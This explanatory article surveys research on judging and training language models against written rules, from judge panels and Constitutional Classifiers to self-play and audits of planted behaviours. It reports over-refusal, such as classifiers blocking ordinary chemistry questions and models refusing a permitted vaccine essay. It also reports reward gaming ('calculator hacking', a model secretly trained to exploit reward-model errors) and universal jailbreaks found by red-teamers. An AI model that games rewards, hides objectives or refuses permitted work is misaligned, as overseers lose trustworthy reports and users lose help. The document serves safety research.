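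More judges don't solve the problem either. Let C be the variance of the error that all judges share and U the variance of each judge's separate error. With J judges, Afrin and Shihab show that:

variance of the average judge's error = C + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

The second formula assumes that the judges are equally generous. If C and U are both 1, the variance of the panel's error is 1.25 with four judges and 1.01 with a hundred, and it cannot fall below 1. The disagreement among judges depends only on U, so it is not a reliable guide to how accurate their average is.

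The value of a panel can also be expressed as a number of independent judges. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, that number is:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are worth two independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Guneet Kohli that found a panel of nine frontier models was worth about two independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with small open models, a panel of four was worth about one and a half independent judges.

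To separate quality from the errors the judges share, a tester needs a measure of quality from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An exact check of the answer to a maths problem is one example. Many testers use a stronger language model instead, but that model's mistakes then look like mistakes by the whole panel. If the model scores an answer two points too high, every judge appears to score it two points too low. Two anchors can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The tester measures the panel's errors against each anchor and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' own mistakes average out in this covariance.

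Afrin and Shihab confirmed this calculation with simulated data, but suitable anchors were hard to find for real tasks. They compared two models from different families as anchors. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to prefer opposite answers. An exact check could serve as one anchor on the maths problems, but with 80 pairs of answers, the resulting limit on the panel's error was too loose to be useful. The researchers estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

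## Training on cases and verdicts from the same source

If a judge makes a mistake in a test, the developer gets a wrong score but can correct the judge and score the same outputs again. If the developer uses the judge's verdicts to train a model, the mistake changes how the model behaves. When that model then writes the next tasks or marks the next answers, the mistake carries into another round of training.

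Suppose the refund shop's assistant learned from years of counter staff conversations to give store credit to people returning gifts. The shop now trains it further on generated customers, rewarding whatever a judge with the written policy accepts. If a few of these customers return gifts, a judge that applies the policy literally will reward refunds to the buyer's card and penalise store credit. The training removes correct behaviour, but the assistant scores higher on a test based on the same policy.

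### A monitor trained from a list of rules

Anthropic uses written rules to train monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but those for mustard gas are not (Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

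A language model without safety training writes requests that fit the categories on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The labels also come from the list, so nobody has to mark the examples by hand. Software removes accidental refusals and adds translated and reworded versions of the examples. The researchers train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers as they appear, so it can stop an answer partway through. They also add harmless requests from other sources, so the list does not determine all of the training data.

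The list determines what the monitor lets through as well as what it blocks. The published example concerns chemical weapons, and its permitted side includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money. A monitor trained on it learns to let those requests through. This is deliberate, because the monitor is meant to screen only for chemical weapons, but it would also learn to let through a topic that somebody had put on the permitted side by mistake.

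Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the generated examples of permitted content, keeping the harmless requests from other sources. Including the generated examples improved the detection of harmful content by over 40 per cent. These examples help because the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly blocks only a small, fixed share of harmless requests. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a more lenient threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more harmful content. Leaving any one of three groups of permitted topics off the list also made the classifiers worse.

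The omission probably showed up so clearly because the harmless requests used to set the thresholds came from real conversations and a public benchmark. If the list left out something forbidden, such as a chemical, the gap would be harder to notice because test questions written from the list would leave it out too. None of the paper's experiments creates such a gap.

### Generated attacks, human testers and real conversations

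A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. They tested the classifiers with generated jailbreaks, human testers and real conversations, and each kind of test supports a different conclusion.

Of the 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 per cent succeeded with the classifiers added. The researchers had kept the methods used in 5,681 of the attempts out of the training examples, so the classifiers had not simply memorised the attacks. No single method worked on all ten test questions.

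In the first human test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak an earlier prototype. None found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was too strict to use.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The questions and grading differed from those in the generated test, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the participants found something that the generated attacks had not included.

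Real conversations are better for measuring how often the classifiers block harmless requests. Among 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They did worse on chemistry. In a sample of users' conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6 per cent by itself and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4 per cent. They also wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one standard benchmark and 26 per cent in a much harder one. None of these figures measures how much harmful content got through.

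In the human tests, an automated grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model had written. Because the grading did not depend on the constitution, it avoided one kind of circularity, but it introduced other errors. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in the first test had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grader rather than in the classifiers. In the public test, the grader was Claude, which refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions. This reluctance to handle dangerous material is a fault in a grader, although it is useful in the model being tested. Running the grader again would have changed 0.26 per cent of the results.

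*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that generates its training data in the same way. Further testing had shown that the two original classifiers could miss harm that was apparent only from the request and the answer together, so the researchers replaced them with one classifier that reads both. A better list of rules would not have solved the problem, because the old monitor lacked the information it needed, like the refund judge who read the chat but not the payment log.

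To reduce the cost, they then had a cheap classifier screen every conversation and send the suspicious ones to a more capable one. In the final system, a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity does the screening. Human testers found these numbers of serious weaknesses:

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
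| One classifier for the whole conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. However, a rate based on a single weakness is imprecise. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although its participants had found none.

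The improvement in cost and false alarms is clearer. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first version.

The probe learned from the same generated examples as the classifiers. Even so, on attacks written by people, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than either alone. Monitors trained on the same data can therefore make partly different mistakes. They still share a definition of harm, so both would probably miss harmful content on a topic that the list wrongly permits.

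### Training a model on the text of its rules

A classifier doesn't change the model it guards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for training the rules into the model itself, and the company used it for its o-series reasoning models. Earlier methods used written rules only to label training examples, so a model had to infer the rules from the labels.

OpenAI starts with a set of prompts sorted into safety categories and a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each prompt, it puts the relevant rules into the model's instructions, and the model reasons about them before answering. A reward model that also has access to the rules scores the answers and filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the instructions and trains the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In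 a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The same rules therefore shape the answers, select the training examples and help determine the rewards. If a rule is wrong, the model writes a wrong answer, the filter keeps it and the reward reinforces it.

After training, correcting the document isn't enough to change what the assistant does. If a shop trained its assistant to remember its refund policy and later wanted to add a rule about gifts, it would have to train the assistant again or override what it learned. If the shop had instead pasted the policy into the assistant's instructions, it could add the rule there, and the assistant would follow it in the next conversation.

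OpenAI reports that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing malicious requests on the public benchmark StrongREJECT and at answering harmless ones on XSTest, another public benchmark. A model can't improve on both just by refusing more often. Both benchmarks come from outside OpenAI, so the result doesn't depend only on the company's own reading of its rules. But o1 differed from the other models in other ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the training.

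*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) later used the method to pass safety reasoning from a stronger reasoning model to a weaker one, which was trained on the stronger model's examples. Larger teacher models showed greater safety capability. The student presumably also learns the teacher's misreadings. The paper attributes some of the unsafe behaviour after training to the base model, which suggests that learning the rules doesn't completely replace earlier habits.

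### A model that rewards itself

In the work on written rules, people supplied at least the rules. In self-play, a model learns from tasks that it or a copy of it sets, and the verdict can come from the model, a vote among its answers, or a program.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model to judge its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions and answers written by people, and on 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, which they had checked against human rankings. In each later round, they generated new instructions and the model wrote four answers to each. The model scored each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and used the improved model to write and score answers in the next round.

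| | Human examples only | After one self-scored round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Length of answers, compared with the first model | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model's verdicts did not get worse by this measure, but most of their improvement came from human-checked examples. The model agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time before it had seen any examples of scoring. The human-checked examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-scored rounds added only 3. The rankings covered answers that people had written, so the model might have remained accurate on those while becoming too generous to its own answers, which were getting longer.

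Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the higher win rate, because judges often give longer answers higher scores. When they compared answers to 50 instructions blind, they too preferred the later models. But the maths results, which don't depend on anyone's preferences, fell slightly. They suggest that their instructions contained too little reasoning, and that the training mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

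This experiment provides little evidence about whether a model's tasks become less varied, because a separate, fixed model wrote most of the instructions from human examples. It also lasted only two self-scored rounds.

### Labels by majority vote

R-Zero, a method from 2025, removes the human examples as well. It starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes the two phases of this kind of training. In the first, the solver stays fixed and answers each of the challenger's questions several times. R-Zero rewards the challenger according to how much those answers agree, which steers it towards questions at the edge of the solver's ability. In the second phase, the challenger stays fixed and writes new questions. The solver's most common answer to each question becomes the label, and training makes the solver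 more likely to give that answer. The next round begins with the updated solver.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving the answer 12 in six attempts and the correct answer, 15, in the other four. The label is 12, so training will make the solver answer 12 more often. The same procedure would have helped if the six matching answers had been correct.

A related method shows how quickly this can happen. In the loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. For two possible answers, y and y', training aims for:

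log(new(y)/old(y)) − log(new(y')/old(y')) = log old(y) − log old(y')

Here old and new are the probabilities before and after a round. If training achieves this exactly, rearranging gives:

new(y)/new(y') = (old(y)/old(y'))²

Each round therefore squares the odds. If the model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the first answer's share rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three, whether it is right or wrong.

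Suppose the model favours the right answer in this way on 70 per cent of questions and the wrong one on the other 30 per cent. Its average accuracy starts at 54 per cent and reaches 68 per cent after three rounds. Accuracy can't rise above 70 per cent, however, and on the other 30 per cent of questions the model now gives the wrong answer almost every time. This calculation ignores the possibility that learning from one question helps with others, which would change the limit. Agreement alone can't show which answers are wrong, as with a panel of judges that share an error.

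R-Zero's labels will also probably become less accurate as the solver improves, because the challenger is supposed to write harder questions, and the most common answer to a harder question is more likely to be wrong.

Progress seems to stop early. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with R-Zero and found that training stagnated at about the time when earlier work had reported a plateau in the solver's ability. *R-Diverse* attributes such stagnation to what it calls a diversity illusion, in which questions look varied but are not. For example, a hundred word problems about trains, shops and swimming pools may all need the same two steps of arithmetic. The paper therefore measures variety by the reasoning skills the questions exercise, and reports more sustained improvement as a result.

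Performance doesn't always plateau early. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models to reason about images without any outside data. One model's average score on visual maths rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds, and its overall accuracy was still improving after five.

### Labels from running a program

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with Python. One model both sets and solves tasks about short programs. In one kind of task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. If the program works, the model tries to predict the output without running the program, and Python checks the prediction. In the other kinds, the model has to work out a missing input or program.

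The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks:

reward for a task = 0 if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, while tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing. To encourage variety, the researchers show the model some of its earlier tasks and ask for something different.

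Training only on code raised average maths scores by 10.9 percentage points for one model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for a version specialised in coding. Specialist coding models trained on tasks chosen by people improved by only 0.65 points in maths. On maths and coding combined, the best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. Larger models also gained more, as coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

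A label from Python doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. If the model predicts that a program will print 12 but the program prints 15, the label is 15 in every round. But Python checks only the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning during this training, and the reward did not discourage it.

### Filtering the tasks or improving the verdicts

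Researchers have often tried to stabilize self-play by improving the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared this with filtering the tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of programs it had written itself, much as in Absolute Zero. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward came either from Python or from agreement among its own answers. In the agreement version, the model answered each question 16 times, and an answer that appeared k times earned k/16.

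Before training, the model predicted 14 per cent of outputs correctly. These were the results when Python determined the reward for setting tasks:

| Reward for solving tasks | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Python's output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreement among the model's answers | 67% | 0.2% |

With the filter, the model learned almost as much from agreement among its own answers as from the true outputs. Training without the filter collapsed even when the true outputs were used. The model began to write programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so there was often no stable right answer to learn from.

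The collapse happened differently under the agreement reward. The easiest way to earn the maximum is to give the same answer all 16 times, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, agreement was nearly perfect and accuracy was close to zero. A developer who could see only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded. Surprisingly, the collapse was faster when Python, rather than the model's own claimed answers, determined the reward for setting tasks. Pu and colleagues think this is because Python steered the model towards clean, well-structured tasks, on which its answers could converge more easily.

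The researchers repeated the experiment with a tiny programming language in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. Without the filter, models that learned from agreement still got worse, falling from 53 per cent to 38 or 18 per cent, while models that learned from the true answers stayed near their starting level. Training can therefore be stable without a filter if the verdicts come from outside and every task has a definite answer, but only the filtered runs clearly improved in this experiment.

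Small leaks in the filter were hard to detect with ordinary tests. In runs that used no outside verdicts, Pu and colleagues let in a fixed share of the programs that should have failed:

| Faulty programs admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5 per cent, accuracy had hardly changed, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks had grown from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40 per cent, the model had lost the ability it was being trained for, yet its average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level. Measuring the gap between agreement and accuracy during training would have given an earlier warning, but this requires true answers for at least some of the tasks.

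In another run, the researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then let in 5 per cent of the faulty programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a run that kept the strict filter. Letting in the same share from the start had done almost no harm, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

The supply of useful tasks ran out despite the filter. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's proposed programs were suitable, mainly because so few were at the right level of difficulty. With the true outputs as reward, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from tasks it had already stored. Reliable labels prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving after about 440 steps. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

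These results come from one small model and a narrow kind of task, but they suggest that improving the judge isn't always the first priority, since a check on the generator mattered more here. Python can do that check with little compute by running a program twice, but it can't check in the same way whether an assistant has been tactful.

### Tasks from documents, and tasks without a checkable answer

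Outside documents can supply both new material and answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) contrasts R-Zero, which has no outside source, with SPICE, which retrieves passages from a large document collection and bases its questions and answers on them. The paper's method, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the challenger some human-written examples. It then trains the solver on medium-difficulty questions from both the generated and the human sets.

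*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that search for information. One part of the system writes difficult questions whose answers can be verified, and another learns to find the answers. These agents trained without any questions from people, yet they matched or beat strong agents trained on human-made examples. According to the paper, earlier self-play methods often did poorly on questions about the wider world, partly because their data wasn't varied enough.

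A document makes a label depend less on the answer the model would give without it, but if the model misreads a passage while writing a question, the label will contain the wrong answer. The document may also be wrong or out of date, and training will then reproduce its errors, just as it would reproduce errors in a written policy.

The case for self-play is weakest in fields where neither a program nor a document can settle the answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that a model setting tasks in such fields will favour clean, familiar ones and neglect rarer challenges such as subtle metaphors. Without a reliable success rate to measure difficulty, the model may also alternate between trivial tasks and impossible ones. The paper presents both problems as open research questions, not measured results.

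Many safety judgements are of this kind. Yuan and colleagues suggested that a self-rewarding model might get better at judging safety with each round and so catch harder cases, but they did not test this. Their maths results and Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs give some reason to doubt it.

Even a program gives wrong verdicts if the rule it applies is wrong. If the refund shop used a program to check that every refund went to the card that paid, the verdicts would stay consistent through every round of training, but they would still penalise giving store credit for returned presents. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because the model has to work out what a program prints, and whatever Python prints is the right answer.

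## Finding what the specification leaves out

Correcting a flawed refund policy takes outside evidence, meaning evidence about the assistant that comes from neither the policy nor the models that apply it. Applying the policy more consistently doesn't correct it. Outside evidence can improve the scenarios, the verdicts or both. Most of it takes more work to get than another thousand scenarios generated from the same policy, because a person has to do some of the reading.

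### Requests that set two values against each other

SpecEval generated prompts for one statement at a time, which is unlikely to show where two statements conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) instead based its scenarios on a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". This list is far more detailed than a typical specification.

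They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests where an assistant can't fully satisfy both values. The models also rewrote each request so that the user leaned towards one value or the other. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. This produced over 410,000 requests, and the analysis focused on about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

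Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 for answers that strongly oppose it to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and a language model placed every answer on the scale. Zhang and colleagues then calculated:

disagreement = the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the models

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is what results if half the models score 5 for a value and half score 2. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on more than 70,000.

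OpenAI trains its models to follow the same Model Spec, so if they handle a request very differently, the document may leave unclear how to respond. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole Model Spec and had them vote on whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if most judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous.

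| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five OpenAI models failed |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the rate at which all five models failed rose from 0.7 per cent in the range with the least disagreement to 9.7 per cent in the range with the most. Five quite different answers that all fail suggest that no answer would pass. The researchers read some of these cases and confirmed that rules conflicted. For example, if a request might be dangerous but might also be for legitimate research, helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

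Even in the highest range, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to about 90 per cent of the requests, so disagreement can help people decide where to look but doesn't prove that the document is at fault. The rate depends heavily on the judges, who agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.42). If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the rate would have been 49.4 per cent instead of 9.7. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it for leaving out established science.

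Comparing disagreement with the verdicts gives four possibilities:

| | The models disagree | The models agree |
|---|---|---|
| All answers fail | The rules may conflict | The models may share a reading that the judges reject |
| All answers pass | The rules may be too vague to separate good answers from poor ones | The rules are clear, or the models and judges share a mistake |

A request for help making a weapon for self-defence belongs in the bottom left. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun, and the judges passed them all, although only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

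The top right contains a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, although under the Model Spec they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement among the models would have missed this case. The researchers found it only because the judges interpreted the rules differently from the models. If the judges had shared the models' interpretation, the refusals would have ended up in the bottom right with the answers that deserved to pass.

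The method needs millions of model answers but little human time until somebody reads the flagged cases. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang and colleagues add that the list favours values Claude expresses, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that models may also disagree because their training data differs.

Anyone who copies the method should let the models answer freely, as Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did in *Mind the Gap*. They had 24 models choose between pairs of values and allowed them to answer "equal" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of answers to abstract comparisons were one of these two. A test that forced a choice between the values would have recorded a firm priority in all those cases, and a developer might then rewrite a specification to correct a preference created by the test format.

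### Mixing generated and handwritten scenarios

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) combined scenarios from three sources into a set of 904 covering 37 behaviours. They used Bloom to generate scenarios from descriptions and Petri to look for behaviour that nobody had described. They wrote others by hand, drawing on documented incidents and on experience of trying to make models misbehave. A scenario based on an incident can include a situation that nobody would have inferred from a definition of the behaviour.

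People reviewed every machine-generated scenario before it entered the set. Such review improves quality, but the reviewers also checked that each scenario matched the definition of the behaviour it was meant to test. If the definition was too narrow, a reviewer might discard a good scenario.

Petrova and Burden also had 100 people rate 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five people rating each one:

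| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Clear what the user wants | 4.35 |
| Important for an AI to handle well | 4.23 |
| Tests the behaviour it claims to test | 4.17 |
| Feels natural | 3.91 |
| Likely to occur in real use | 3.86 |

The reported overall realism score, 4.10, is the average of all five ratings. But only the last two ratings are about realism, and those average about 3.9. This is still fairly high for a set that includes deliberate attacks, which few ordinary users would attempt.

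Ratings of how believable the scenarios are can show that a generator writes artificial conversations, but not that a kind of conversation is missing, because the raters see only the scenarios that exist. For example, a hundred people could agree that every customer in the refund tests is believable without noticing that none of them is returning a gift.

To check the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, 50 participants scored 50 conversations, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84. They also marked which problems from a list each conversation contained, but here they hardly agreed with the judge, scoring 0.11 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge therefore often reached the same verdict as people for different reasons, which gives less assurance that its verdicts would match people's on conversations unlike these 50. Petrova and Burden warn that language-model judges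 may share blind spots, and that the paper's scenarios may miss failures that appear only in real use or that only a specialist would think of.

### Judges that work differently

Since judges from different model families still share many errors, a tester might try a judge that isn't an ordinary language model. This approach produced very different results in two studies from 2026.

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, compared a language-model judge with a much smaller model, the auditor, which Shin had trained from scratch to detect when a system's behaviour doesn't match its claims. Shin used a simple classifier to read verdicts from the auditor's internal activity. Three language models wrote 720 replies, half of them under instructions to flatter the user, encourage dependence or make up memories. A separate language model labelled 225 replies as actually showing such behaviour,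 and Shin treated these labels as the right answers.

The judge and the auditor were both right about 484 replies. The auditor alone was right about 39, the judge alone about 170, and neither about 27. A tester can combine them by flagging a reply if either one objects, or only if both do:

| | Judge alone | Either objects | Both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad replies caught (recall) | 0.716 | 0.880 | 0.507 |
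| Share of good replies wrongly flagged | 0.004 | 0.253 | 0 |

Adding the auditor's objections catches 37 more bad replies but wrongly flags 123 more good ones, and someone would have to sort out these false alarms. The auditor still does better than chance, since flagging a quarter of the replies at random would have caught only about 16 of the 64 bad replies that the judge missed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges applied written criteria to material that people had already marked, including essays, conversations and chemistry answers.

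For each of seven sets of material, the researchers took the 12 errors that a decision model made with the most confidence. On these errors, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. Across all of Jev's errors, the gap between observed and expected agreement was smaller, at 9 to 34 percentage points. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

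The source of the right answers could explain much of the difference between the studies. Rao and Callison-Burch used human marks, so a mistake that all the machines made still counted as a mistake. Shin used another language model's labels, so if that model and the judge both missed the same subtle flattery, Shin would have counted the judge as correct. Shin accepts that some of the judge's apparent accuracy may be agreement between two similar models, and calls a set of human labels the decisive next step.

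The judges also had different information. Jev, the Decider and the language models all read the same criteria and text, while Shin's auditor had learned from its own set of over 800,000 examples. Shin suggests that the auditor detects traces of the instructions behind a reply, whereas the judge reads the reply's content. A judge with a new design but the same information may have less opportunity to make different mistakes.

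Lower accuracy can also make errors look more distinctive. The auditor misjudged 27 per cent of the replies and the judge misjudged 9 per cent, so the auditor was bound to make many errors that the judge didn't. Those errors, on the 170 replies that only the judge got right, are no use as a check.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several reasons for the shared errors, including common training data and conventions that the human markers followed but the written criteria omit. On one set of learners' essays, the human markers gave one of the top two grades in 36.3 per cent of cases, while Jev and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2 per cent. If the markers had an unwritten understanding of what deserves a top grade, every judge working from the criteria would lack it, just as every judge of the refund assistant lacks the gift rule. An unwritten understanding can't be the whole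 explanation, because the Decider read the same criteria and matched the human grades on these essays much more often. The study's data can't separate the possible causes.

A second judge costs little to run, and it can expose a fault in the first judge's reasoning or training. It would need other information, such as the payment log or the counter staff's past decisions, to expose a fault in the policy.

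### Faults planted by someone who has not seen the tests

Testers can measure what they miss by having someone else plant a fault without telling them what it is. The quirks planted in Bloom's validation can't measure this, because the researchers used the same description for each quirk and its tests.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues separated the people who trained a model from those who audited it. One team at Anthropic secretly trained the model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would score highly. The team trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five.

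Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model and its training data, and they discovered its objective after finding the small part of the data that mentioned the supposed errors. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Four teams with different skills are too few for a firm comparison, and Marks and colleagues warn that a fault spelled out in training documents may be unrealistically easy to find. Still, the result suggests that looking at a new source of information can help more than asking the model more questions.

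In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of exercise. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examine them. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9 per cent when it could also read conversations that Petri had generated from its default instructions.

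Those instructions mostly concerned high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which was too narrow a range to cover the planted behaviours. With Petri's conversations, the investigator recognised models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But the conversations distracted it from a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it identified in 37 of 64 runs with them and 60 without. If the tests and faults had come from the same description, the experiment would probably not have revealed how narrow the default instructions were.

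The results also depended on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Their best tool succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the average was about 31 per cent on models that had learned it from example conversations. A detection rate for planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for faults that arise by accident. The two sides were also less separate than in the earlier exercise, because the same researchers planted the behaviours, built the investigator and tuned its tools on 12 of the models.

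Researchers can also plant faults in the specification. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to make 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written scoring guides by removing criteria, making the wording vague and introducing other defects. GPT-5.5 then measured 17 properties of each guide, and a simple classifier used these measurements to identify the kind of damage correctly 75.0 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the guides directly, was correct 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised an undamaged guide only 18 per cent of the time.

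The comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged guide and its original, while Claude saw only the guide. This matters most for missing criteria, since removing them makes the guide shorter than its original. Nobody has a complete version of the refund policy to compare with the one-page version. Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 undamaged guides gave more weight to less important criteria, but GPT-5.5 judged importance by playing a panel of five experts.

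### Reading a random sample of real use

Real users supply scenarios that no generator produced. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI can use them before releasing a model. The researchers take random ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. The mix of situations closely resembles real use, so the remaining problems are sampling enough conversations and recognising what is wrong with the replies.

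This method would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new way GPT-5.1 gamed its rewards, before OpenAI released the model. But its estimates can be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the live one. The sample also leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files.

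GPT-5 Thinking, rather than people, decided which replies counted as misbehaviour. The sample therefore corrects the choice of scenarios but not a mistake in the grader's instructions. In the refund shop example, the sample would include real gift returns, but a grader given the policy would pass the replies to them.

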